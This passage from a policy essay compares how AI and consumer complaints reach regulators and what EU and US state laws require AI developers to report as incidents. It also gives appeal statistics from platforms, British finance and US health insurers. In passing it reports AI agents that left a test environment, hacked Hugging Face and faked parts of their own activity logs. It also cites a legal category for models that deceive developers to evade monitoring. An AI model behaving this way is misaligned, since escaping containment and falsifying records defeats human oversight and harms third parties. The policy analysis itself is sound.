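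She might also have had trouble finding the authority. Member states had to appoint theirs by 2 August 2025, but in April 2026 the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those eight appointments still awaited final approval. More countries may have appointed theirs since then. There is also less to complain about under the Act for now, because the EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 or later.

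For some AI systems the relevant authority is the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is an online form that people and organisations can use to complain to the Office. They must give their name and contact details, the country of the incident and a detailed description of the alleged breach. They receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. The warehouse worker would have to identify herself to the Office, though it promises to treat complaints confidentially.

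The form covers only the systems that the AI Office alone supervises. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes two groups. The first is systems whose developer also built the general-purpose model they run on (a model that can do many kinds of task). The second is AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Instagram, TikTok and Google Search. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure.

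| What the person wants to report | Where the complaint goes |
|---|---|
| A chatbot whose maker also developed the model | AI Office form |
| An AI feature inside a very large platform | AI Office form |
| An app that runs on a model rented from another company | National authority |
| A model developer that skipped a required risk assessment | No form for the public |

To choose between the first and third rows, Mara would have to know who developed the model behind her app. The last row is there because the form doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. All these companies must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.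 So a member of the public has no form for reporting a breach of the rules for the most advanced models.

The gap exists because Article 85 of the Act sends complaints to market surveillance authorities, while the Commission separately enforces the rules on AI models. Under the Act, only companies that build products on the models have a right to complain about breaches of those rules, though the AI Office also takes anonymous reports from insiders.

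There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because most of the duties concern documents and tests inside a company, and outsiders will seldom know whether the company has met them. But outsiders sometimes see the results. Suppose Tomas, who looks after a clinic's website, finds that an AI agent broke into it and traces the agent to a developer's test. The break-in might show that the developer had failed to control a serious risk, or it might be an incident that the developer should have reported. Tomas can call the police or write the AI Office an ordinary letter, but he would have no reference number, and the Office has not publicly promised to reply to letters like his.

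### The American complaint database

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has accepted complaints about financial companies since 2011. For most of that time, people could complain to it without first contacting the company, although Bankrate's *How to file a complaint with the CFPB* (2025) advised readers that trying the company first might be quicker.

The CFPB's *Submit a complaint about a financial product or service* page explains the complaint process. Suppose Ruth's bank freezes her account after its fraud software flags a transfer from her sister. She describes the problem online, which usually takes less than ten minutes, and the CFPB forwards her complaint to the bank. Companies generally respond within 15 days, but may take up to 60 if they first explain that they need longer. Ruth then has 60 days to comment on the response. The CFPB shares complaints with state and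 federal agencies and publishes details without the complainant's name.

The bank still gets the first chance to fix the problem, as it would in Britain, but the regulator has a copy of the complaint from the first day and sees the bank's reply. If Mara's country had a system like this for chatbots, she could have complained in mid-April, when her friend showed her the post. The regulator would have had her complaint when the feature had harmed about 15,000 people, instead of 40,000.

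The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) covers 6.6 million complaints from 2025. The agency sent 90% of them to more than 4,000 companies, nearly always within a day. Companies gave only an explanation in 53% of cases. In 37% they provided some relief other than money, such as correcting a record, and in under 1% they paid money. Companies reported paying about $105 million in total, though these figures are unverified. About three-quarters of that went to people complaining about bank accounts and credit cards, though those complaints were only 3% of submissions.

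The report also weakens the worry that direct access will lead people to bypass companies that could have helped them. Among people who complained about credit cards, 93% said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, compared with 92% for bank accounts and 84% for debt collection. These figures are self-reported, and the CFPB notes that companies report different rates. Still, they suggest that most people try the company first without a rule requiring it.

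The database's most distinctive feature was the narratives, in which people described their problem in their own words and could choose to have the CFPB publish them. By 2023 the ten largest American banks all used chatbots for customer service, but no government complaint form had a category for AI. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the agency who helped design the system, recounts in *Complaints.gov* (2025) that a search of the narratives for the word "human" brought up long accounts of people trying to reach one. One complainant had made 19 attempts over two days. A form's categories cover only the problems its designers thought of, so free text is especially useful for detecting new ones.

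The narratives also informed several investigations at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, according to Jacobs (2026) in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop most of their work, and in October he promised to close the agency within months. The complaint system kept running, and companies answered 99.6% of the complaints it forwarded that year on time. Meyer told WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) that people were probably not getting the results an active regulator would get them. It's unclear from the figures whether this is true. The three big credit bureaus gave non-monetary relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, but complaints to the agency doubled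 over the same period, and nobody knows how many of the extra ones were genuine.

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added three pages of warnings to its complaint form. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reports that the first page tells consumers, in capital letters, to dispute credit report errors with the credit bureau before complaining. Law firm Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that they must then wait 45 days after that dispute, or the agency may not process the complaint. The United States has therefore moved from direct access to something close to an exhaustion rule for credit report complaints.

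The CFPB says the law requires people to go to the credit bureau first. Chi Chi Wu, in the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), replies that nothing in the Act that created the agency requires this. The CFPB relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to investigate when a consumer disputes an entry, and requires the CFPB to pass on complaints from people who appear to have disputed one. That statute doesn't forbid the agency to accept complaints from anyone else, so the new rule looks more like a policy choice than a legal necessity.

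In June 2026 the CFPB announced that people opening an online account would have to verify both an email address and a mobile number. It was also considering a way for credit bureaus to send back complaints from people who had not disputed the error first. That would let the bureaus decide which complaints against them count as premature.

Companies already have some power of this kind. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, and one credit bureau returned more than 90% of them. That bureau may have received far more fraudulent complaints than its two main rivals, or used the label more freely. The CFPB found that companies had applied the categories for returned complaints differently. It leaves complaints returned as fraud out of its public database, so that bureau's use of the label kept more than 400,000 complaints out of public view.

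Then, on 14 August 2026, the CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives. It called them unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and said that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies, and it has moved the old narratives to an online reading room.

In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Scott Pluta (2026) points out that companies could publish a response beside each narrative, and that no narrative appeared until the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer. Pluta also compares the narratives with Amazon and Google reviews, which are unverified too. This argument is weaker, since those reviews can also mislead.

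The CFPB is right that the narratives are a poor guide to which bank treats its customers best, because the people who complain aren't a random sample. But a few dozen accounts of people trapped by a chatbot are enough to show that the problem exists, and an official can then measure it. Officials can still read new narratives to spot such problems, but journalists and researchers no longer have an easy way to do so, which matters more when the agency is less active.

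### A single complaints service

Few people know which agency to write to. Meyer counted at least 176 federal and state bodies in the United States that take consumer complaints, each with its own form. Only the CFPB's system had a public database of individual complaints or a systematic way for companies to reply. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices generally, received 6.47 million reports in 2024 and treats them as tips for investigators. It doesn't reply to them or ask companies to reply. Meyer argues that people who hear nothing back are less likely to complain again. The same could happen with complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act.

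The December 2025 proposal is for a national service called Complaints.gov, an approach Meyer calls "no wrong door". It would start as a simple website that directs people to the right agency. For example, it would tell someone in Alabama whose insurer had refused a claim that the state insurance commissioner handles such complaints. Next, agencies could connect their own forms to a shared system, so that a complaint sent to the wrong office would still reach the right one. In the final phase, people could file and track complaints on Complaints.gov itself, and the public could search the narratives of those who agreed to publication.

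The first phase looks cheap and useful, and it doesn't depend on the later ones. It would help people who know that a company has harmed them but not where to go. Meyer doesn't estimate the cost of the later phases. The CFPB's experience since then exposes a weakness in the plan. The agency had discretion over whether to publish narratives, and it stopped in a day. Meyer suggests that an existing government technology team could run Complaints.gov, or that Congress could authorise it. Only a law requiring publication would protect the service from the same reversal.

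### Trivial and mass-produced complaints

The most serious objection to direct access is that it invites more complaints than anyone can read. Complaints to the CFPB about credit reports rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025. The agency blames firms that promise to repair people's credit scores, social media personalities who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that file on people's behalf. It says duplicate and spurious complaints make it harder to spot real risks. AI strengthens this objection because an agent can write a thousand plausible complaints for very little money. Rising numbers have also put pressure on Britain's data protection regulator, which takes complaints directly.

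Advocates question how much of the growth comes from abuse. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse and no test for telling it from genuine complaints. Credit bureaus gave some relief in 2.1 million cases, which suggests that many complaints had merit, though a bureau may sometimes delete a disputed entry because that is cheaper than checking it.

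The increase is also concentrated in credit reports. Complaints to the CFPB about them grew more than 37-fold between 2019 and 2025, while all other complaints grew roughly fourfold, to about 830,000. Yet consumers see the February warnings before filing any kind of complaint, including Ruth's about her frozen account.

Even for credit reports, sending people to the company first is an odd way to reduce bulk filing. A credit repair firm's software can file a dispute with the credit bureau, wait 45 days and then file the complaint, at almost no extra cost. The same wait is much harder for a person who has just lost a flat because of a false entry. The rule may therefore remove more genuine complaints than mass-produced ones. Checking identities and grouping near-identical complaints would target bulk filing better. A phone check excludes some people, but it takes a minute, and supporters of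 direct access could accept it without giving up much.

An authority can also refuse abusive complaints one by one. Austria's data protection authority turned away a person who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the number alone didn't make them excessive, and that the authority would have to show an abusive intention. The ruling protects people with many genuine grievances, but showing intention case by case is slow for an authority that faces thousands of bulk filers.

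How much a flood of complaints harms an authority depends on what it must do for each complainant. The CFPB can forward millions of complaints because the companies write the answers. A market surveillance authority under the AI Act could sort its complaints by product and investigate only the products that draw many. A data protection authority has to handle each complaint and report back on it, so a hundred thousand machine-written complaints could leave it with little time for Mara's.

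## The case for making AI companies report incidents themselves

Direct access and the firm-first rule both depend on a harmed person noticing the harm and complaining. The chatbot company can spot signs of harm in its own data before anyone complains. Suppose its engineers track how long people use the app and see by 8 March, a week after the pleading feature went live, that the average conversation after midnight has doubled in length. If a law gave the company 15 days to report this, the regulator would hear by 23 March, when the feature had harmed about 7,000 people. Mara couldn't have written before mid-April, when it had harmed 15,000.

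A developer usually has the logs, the model's instructions and the date of every change, so it can connect thousands of cases that each look like bad luck to the person affected. A regulator can also fine a company for failing to report an incident, but nobody would fine a person like Mara for abandoning a complaint. Self-reporting also avoids most of the bulk filing that troubled the CFPB, because each report comes from a company the regulator can identify and question.

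In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Ziosi (2026) adds that officials who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait for evidence may act too late. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, hold much of the evidence and expertise, so making them disclose what they know shortens the wait, as long as government bodies check what they say.

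The argument assumes that the company knows first, which is often true but not always. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have worked for the companies, so the figure doesn't show that customers noticed first, but the monitors clearly missed many incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. A chatbot company can see that conversations have grown longer, but it won't know whether users are losing sleep unless someone there asks, and it has little reason to ask if it earns money from long conversations.

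### What the laws require

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone. In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process, according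 to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

For now the specific duties come from the EU and three American states.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it alone supervises | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2026 on paper (see below) |
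| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

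The two EU duties cover a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report anything else. Financial firms report less under the Act because another EU law already makes them report major IT failures. According to A&O Shearman, they have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, under the Act.

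It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. A timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the reporting duty as in force from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. If no system legally counts as high-risk before those dates, the duty is in force but binds nobody. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 dates from September 2025, before the postponement, so it doesn't settle the question.

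The Omnibus delay doesn't affect Article 55, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act doesn't specify how many days these developers have to report an incident. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, and in November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow the code. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that a company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Without that assurance, developers' lawyers would have a good reason to advise delay.

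California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
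- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only the last item on the list covers an event that hasn't yet hurt anyone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

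The law, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents involving models trained with less compute. So a company that trained a very capable model with little compute could lawfully choose not to report an incident involving it.

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, tied to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It was amended to use California's, and Illinois has adopted a very similar one. The main difference is the deadline. New York's 72 hours start when the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains, while California's 15 days start when the developer discovers one. Suppose a developer has enough facts by 5 March to believe that a model deceived its monitors, and confirms it on 20 March.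 The report would be due in New York by 8 March but, if "discovering" means confirming, not in California until 4 April.

The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from public records requests, although the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out names and anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. CalMatters points out that readers won't learn which models posed the threat. Researchers could use the summary to count incidents, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose between AI suppliers.

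California may also receive fewer incident reports than its law suggests. The office can let developers comply by following a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, even if that standard doesn't require them to report to California. If the White House process became such a standard, the state might not learn of incidents that its law was written to reveal.

### Three cases tested against the definitions

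These laws require far fewer reports than their titles suggest. The table shows how they apply to a false arrest, a suicide after chatbot use and an AI agent that leaves its test environment.

| Case | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most advanced models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition leads police to arrest the wrong man | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply | Only if such a model was involved | No |
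| A user kills himself after months of talking to a companion chatbot | Usually no | Possibly | No |
| An AI agent leaves its test environment | Usually no | Only if it causes serious harm | Only if it deceives its developer and materially raises catastrophic risk |

Suppose police software matches Daniel's face to a shoplifting video and officers hold him for two nights, although he was at work when the theft happened. In the EU, this kind of face recognition is on the high-risk list, and a wrongful arrest can breach fundamental rights. But the definition of a reportable incident refers to a breach of legal obligations, so the software company might argue that everyone followed the rules and the match was simply wrong. The company might also not know about the mistake, because the police have Daniel's file. In California, the software probably isn't a frontier model, and even if it were,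 nobody died or was injured.

The suicide fits the EU definition more easily, since a death counts even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. But companion chatbots as such aren't on the high-risk list, so Article 73 places no duty on the app's maker. If the app runs on one of the most advanced models, that model's developer would have to report the death under Article 55. But a developer that rents its model to thousands of apps may never hear of the death, and could reasonably doubt that its model caused it. Under California law, the death doesn't count as a loss of control, because the chatbot was working as its maker intended, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The 24-hour rule doesn't make the death reportable either, because it only speeds up reports of critical safety incidents.

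Mara's chatbot falls outside the reporting rules in the same way. In the EU, serious harm to the health of the 1,000 worst-affected users would meet the definition of a serious incident, but the maker of a companion app has no duty to report it. In California, their injuries don't come from the kind of event the law is aimed at, which CalMatters describes in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. So none of the five duties in the first table would require the company to file the 23 March report that would have warned the regulator so early.

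An agent that slips out of a test and does nothing else causes no harm, so the EU definition excludes it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, which usually leaves only the Article 55 duty. If the escaped agent breaks into the website of Tomas's clinic, the developer has to decide whether a few days of disruption amount to serious harm to property. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, but that doesn't show that the law required it.

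An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the same hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like the deception in the fourth item of the state's definition. But they did it during a test, and a developer could argue that a test of hacking skill was bound to provoke such behaviour, and that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. Both are matters of judgement, and the company judges them first. OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

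### Employees and business customers

If a company doesn't report an incident, its own staff are the people most likely to know about it. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies behind general-purpose models and certain AI systems. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can exchange messages with the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox.

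Suppose Anya, an engineer at the company whose model runs Mara's app, reports on Monday 1 March 2027 that her employer has concealed a serious incident. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, by 10 March, and to tell her within 14 working days, by 19 March, whether the matter falls within its powers. It should tell her by 1 June, or by 1 September in exceptional circumstances, what it has done. Mara gets none of these promises if she complains under Article 85. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people like Anya from retaliation when they report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, she would have had to rely mainly on the Office to keep her name secret.

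In California a developer may not retaliate against "covered employees" who raise safety risks, or use contracts to silence them. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. But the law protects only staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that late amendments narrowed, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An accountant who notices that her company paid a hacked firm to stay quiet might be unprotected, even if she knows more than anyone on the safety team.

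Illinois goes further by requiring its large developers to give employees who report a concern monthly updates on it and to send summaries to directors every quarter. Covered employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. New York has one of the shortest reporting deadlines, but its law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so employees there get the least help in revealing a missed deadline.

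Business customers have a separate route in the EU. Article 89(2) of the AI Act lets a "downstream provider", meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken its duties. The complaint must give reasons, identify the developer's contact point, and describe the facts and the rules concerned. The maker of Mara's app could use this route if it rents its model. It sees thousands of conversations and might notice that the model became more manipulative after an update. But its whole product depends on the developer, so it may prefer to ask privately for a fix.

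### Companies judging their own incidents

Critics of self-reporting object that the company decides whether an event is an incident. It has the facts, and reporting them may bring an investigation or a lawsuit. Voluntary reporting was limited before it became mandatory. CalMatters reported at the end of 2025 that only three of the 13 AI companies a Stanford group had studied regularly reported incidents.

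Narrow legal definitions may keep more incidents from being reported than dishonesty does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 50 events in a year that most people would call serious. It detects 40 of them, ten of those meet the legal definition, and it reports nine of the ten. Perfect honesty would add one report, while a definition that covered twice as many events would add nine at the same reporting rate. The two problems overlap, because a company that doesn't want to report will read the definition narrowly. Still, the example suggests that heavier fines alone would achieve little under rules as narrow as California's.

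SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue even for the smallest company in the "large" category. O'Melveny notes that the penalties apply to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report but faces no fine if it doesn't. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. If a company expected publicity about an incident to cost it $5 million in sales, neither fine would be enough to make it report, even if it were certain to get caught.

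This makes California's secrecy look more defensible. A company that knows its report will stay secret loses much less by filing it, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make it file. But outsiders can't tell whether it did. They can check some of a company's other promises, because SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a new coding model without safeguards that its framework required (Fortune, 2026). No authority had ruled on the allegation, but the group could make it only because the framework was public.

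For incidents, the best outside check is the person or company affected. California's Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal that takes reports from the public as well as from developers. If a clinic reports that an agent broke into its website and the developer has reported nothing, an official who reads the clinic's report will know which company to call. But the law requires the office to review developers' reports and only allows it to review the public's. Officials short of time would naturally skip the public's reports and lose their easiest way of catching a company that kept quiet. The clinic would also have to explain why the break-in qualifies as a critical safety incident, which it could hardly do without knowing what had happened inside the developer.

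Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. California's first annual summary is due in 2027 and should give a number. A low number, even zero, would be hard to interpret because it would be consistent with full compliance. Officials have already said that agents hacking another company didn't need a report.

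## How many complaints are lost between tiers, and whether they are the serious ones

Supporters of the firm-first view expect most people who stop after the firm's answer to be satisfied with it, while supporters of direct access expect many of them to have given up, including some of those harmed most. Online platforms, British financial firms and American health insurers publish enough figures to test parts of both claims. Platforms and insurers use software to make or support many of their decisions, so their figures have some bearing on complaints about AI.

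### Online platforms

The best-known figures don't show what share of contested decisions reaches an outside body, because they cover different periods and platforms. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. It also reports that dispute settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform in 52% of the cases they closed, but these disputes come from the first half of 2025 alone and concern only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Dividing one figure by the other therefore gives a misleading rate of one contested decision in 92,000. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) presents both figures as if they covered the same period.

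Matching figures are available for July to December 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website, adds up the reports that very large platforms must file under the Act. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in those six months and wholly or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them. Users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same period. That is about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints, roughly thirty times the rate calculated from the mismatched figures.

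Platforms turned down about 27.6 million of those complaints, and roughly one in 1,800 went further. The true rate may be lower, because the Act lets people skip the internal complaint, and some of the 14,989 may have done so. The calculation also leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

Most users drop out earlier, by never complaining. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million notices of moderation decisions that the eight largest social networks filed for the same half-year. The four networks with the most complaints, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, logged about 37.7 million, equal to about 6% of all eight networks' decisions. So for every million decisions, users contest about 60,000, the platforms reverse about 21,000 of those,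 and around 20 of the remaining 39,000 go to an outside body.

The 6% figure is rough. Some complaints come from people who wanted a post taken down, and those have no matching notice. X filed almost no notices for the first eight weeks of the period, and after that its median notice arrived 31 days after the decision. The platforms' reports also contain implausible numbers, such as YouTube's claim of 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

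Many cases drop out at the outside bodies in ways that the totals don't show. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. Of these, 12,400 fell within its scope and contained enough information. The centre made just under 10,300 decisions, but it saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't send the content, and the centre issued a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging the merits.

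The centre overturned the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed, or 88% if default decisions count as losses for the platform. Default decisions probably also explain why, in the platforms' own reports, outside bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against them. Similarly, Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those where it did a substantive legal review. The lower figure is the better guide to how often platforms get decisions wrong. Some of the article's authors work for User Rights, but that figure is also the less favourable one for the platforms' critics.

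Even the 59% doesn't describe ordinary users very well. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought over 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed cases and won 68% of them. Everyone else won about 54%.

Winning may not help the user, because the decisions don't bind platforms. According to Eder and colleagues, people who complained to User Rights about TikTok got what they wanted in 69% of cases, compared with under 7% for Meta's platforms. A user who hears the Meta figure has a good reason to stop at the internal complaint.

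### British finance

Financial firms received 1.74 million complaints from July to December 2025 and closed 1.72 million, finding for the customer in 55.5% of those closed (FCA, 2026). City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports that the ombudsman received 46,300 complaints from July to September and 47,300 from October to December. Dividing the ombudsman's 93,600 complaints by the firms' 1.74 million gives a pass rate of 5.4% from firms to the ombudsman.

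That is too high, because the two counts cover different products. The FCA's total leaves out many consumer credit complaints, which firms report separately. The ombudsman's total includes them, and car hire purchase was the product it received the most complaints about that year. Comparing one product at a time is better. Customers made 492,149 complaints to firms about current accounts in the half-year, and the ombudsman's annual and quarterly figures imply that it received about 16,500, or 3.4%. For motor insurance the share is about 3.1%, although the firms' category also includes other transport. So around one complaint in 30 goes on to the ombudsman.

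Firms received about 3.57 million complaints in 2025. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 in the year to March 2026 and found for the consumer in 30%, down from 34% the year before, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. These are the latest full-year figures, but the two periods overlap by only nine months.

A low rate of complaints going on to the ombudsman is not a problem in itself when firms side with most of the people who complain. The concern is the people firms turned down, about 765,000 in the half-year. Even if every ombudsman case came from that group, only 12% of them went on and at least 671,000 or so stopped. If the ombudsman would have sided with 30% of those as well, firms wrongly turned away about 201,000 people in six months and nobody corrected those decisions. That estimate is probably too high, since people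 with good cases have more reason to go on, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

### American health insurance

Health insurers in the United States often require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers these decisions in the privately run version of the federal health programme for older Americans. It finds that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of the appeals.

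People appeal far less often when the dispute is about a bill for treatment they have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that individuals buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. By KFF's calculation, insurers upheld 66% of the denials that customers appealed, though its published counts work out to 63%. Customers then took at least 5,881 cases to an independent reviewer, about one for every 14,000 denials.

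Many of the 85 million denials probably did the patient little harm. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25% of them, and cited a lack of medical need for only 5%. Some providers also file a new claim and get paid, while the old claim stays recorded as denied. The 0.3% is therefore a poor measure of how often people contest a refusal that matters to them.

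| System and period | Decisions people could contest | Complaints or appeals to the firm | Firm changed its decision | Cases at an outside body | Outside body sided with the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large platforms, July–December 2025 | 630 million (eight social networks only) | 45.3 million | 39% | 14,989 | 85.5%, probably including default decisions |
| British finance, July–December 2025 | Unknown | 1.74 million | 55.5% | 93,600 | About 30% |
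| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | About 471,500 | 80.7% | About 91,000, sent automatically | Not in KFF's figures |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 85 million | At least 262,982 | 34–37% | At least 5,881 | Unknown |

None of the insurance figures separates decisions made by software from decisions made by staff, so they can't show whether people contest an algorithm's refusal more or less often than a person's. KFF says insurers already use automated systems to process claims, and that the public knows little about these systems.

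### What a high overturn rate shows

When few people appeal and most of them win, that does not by itself show that most of the decisions were wrong. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), came close to arguing that it does. The report looked at requests for a place in a skilled nursing facility, which gives short-term care after a hospital stay. It covered 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members in June 2024, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and that the refusals nobody appealed were a cause for concern.

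The first conclusion follows from the figures. The second is a reasonable worry, but the people who appeal aren't a random sample. A patient whose doctor says the refusal is absurd is more likely to appeal than one whose doctor thinks it was a close call, so the 95% might describe only the clearest mistakes.

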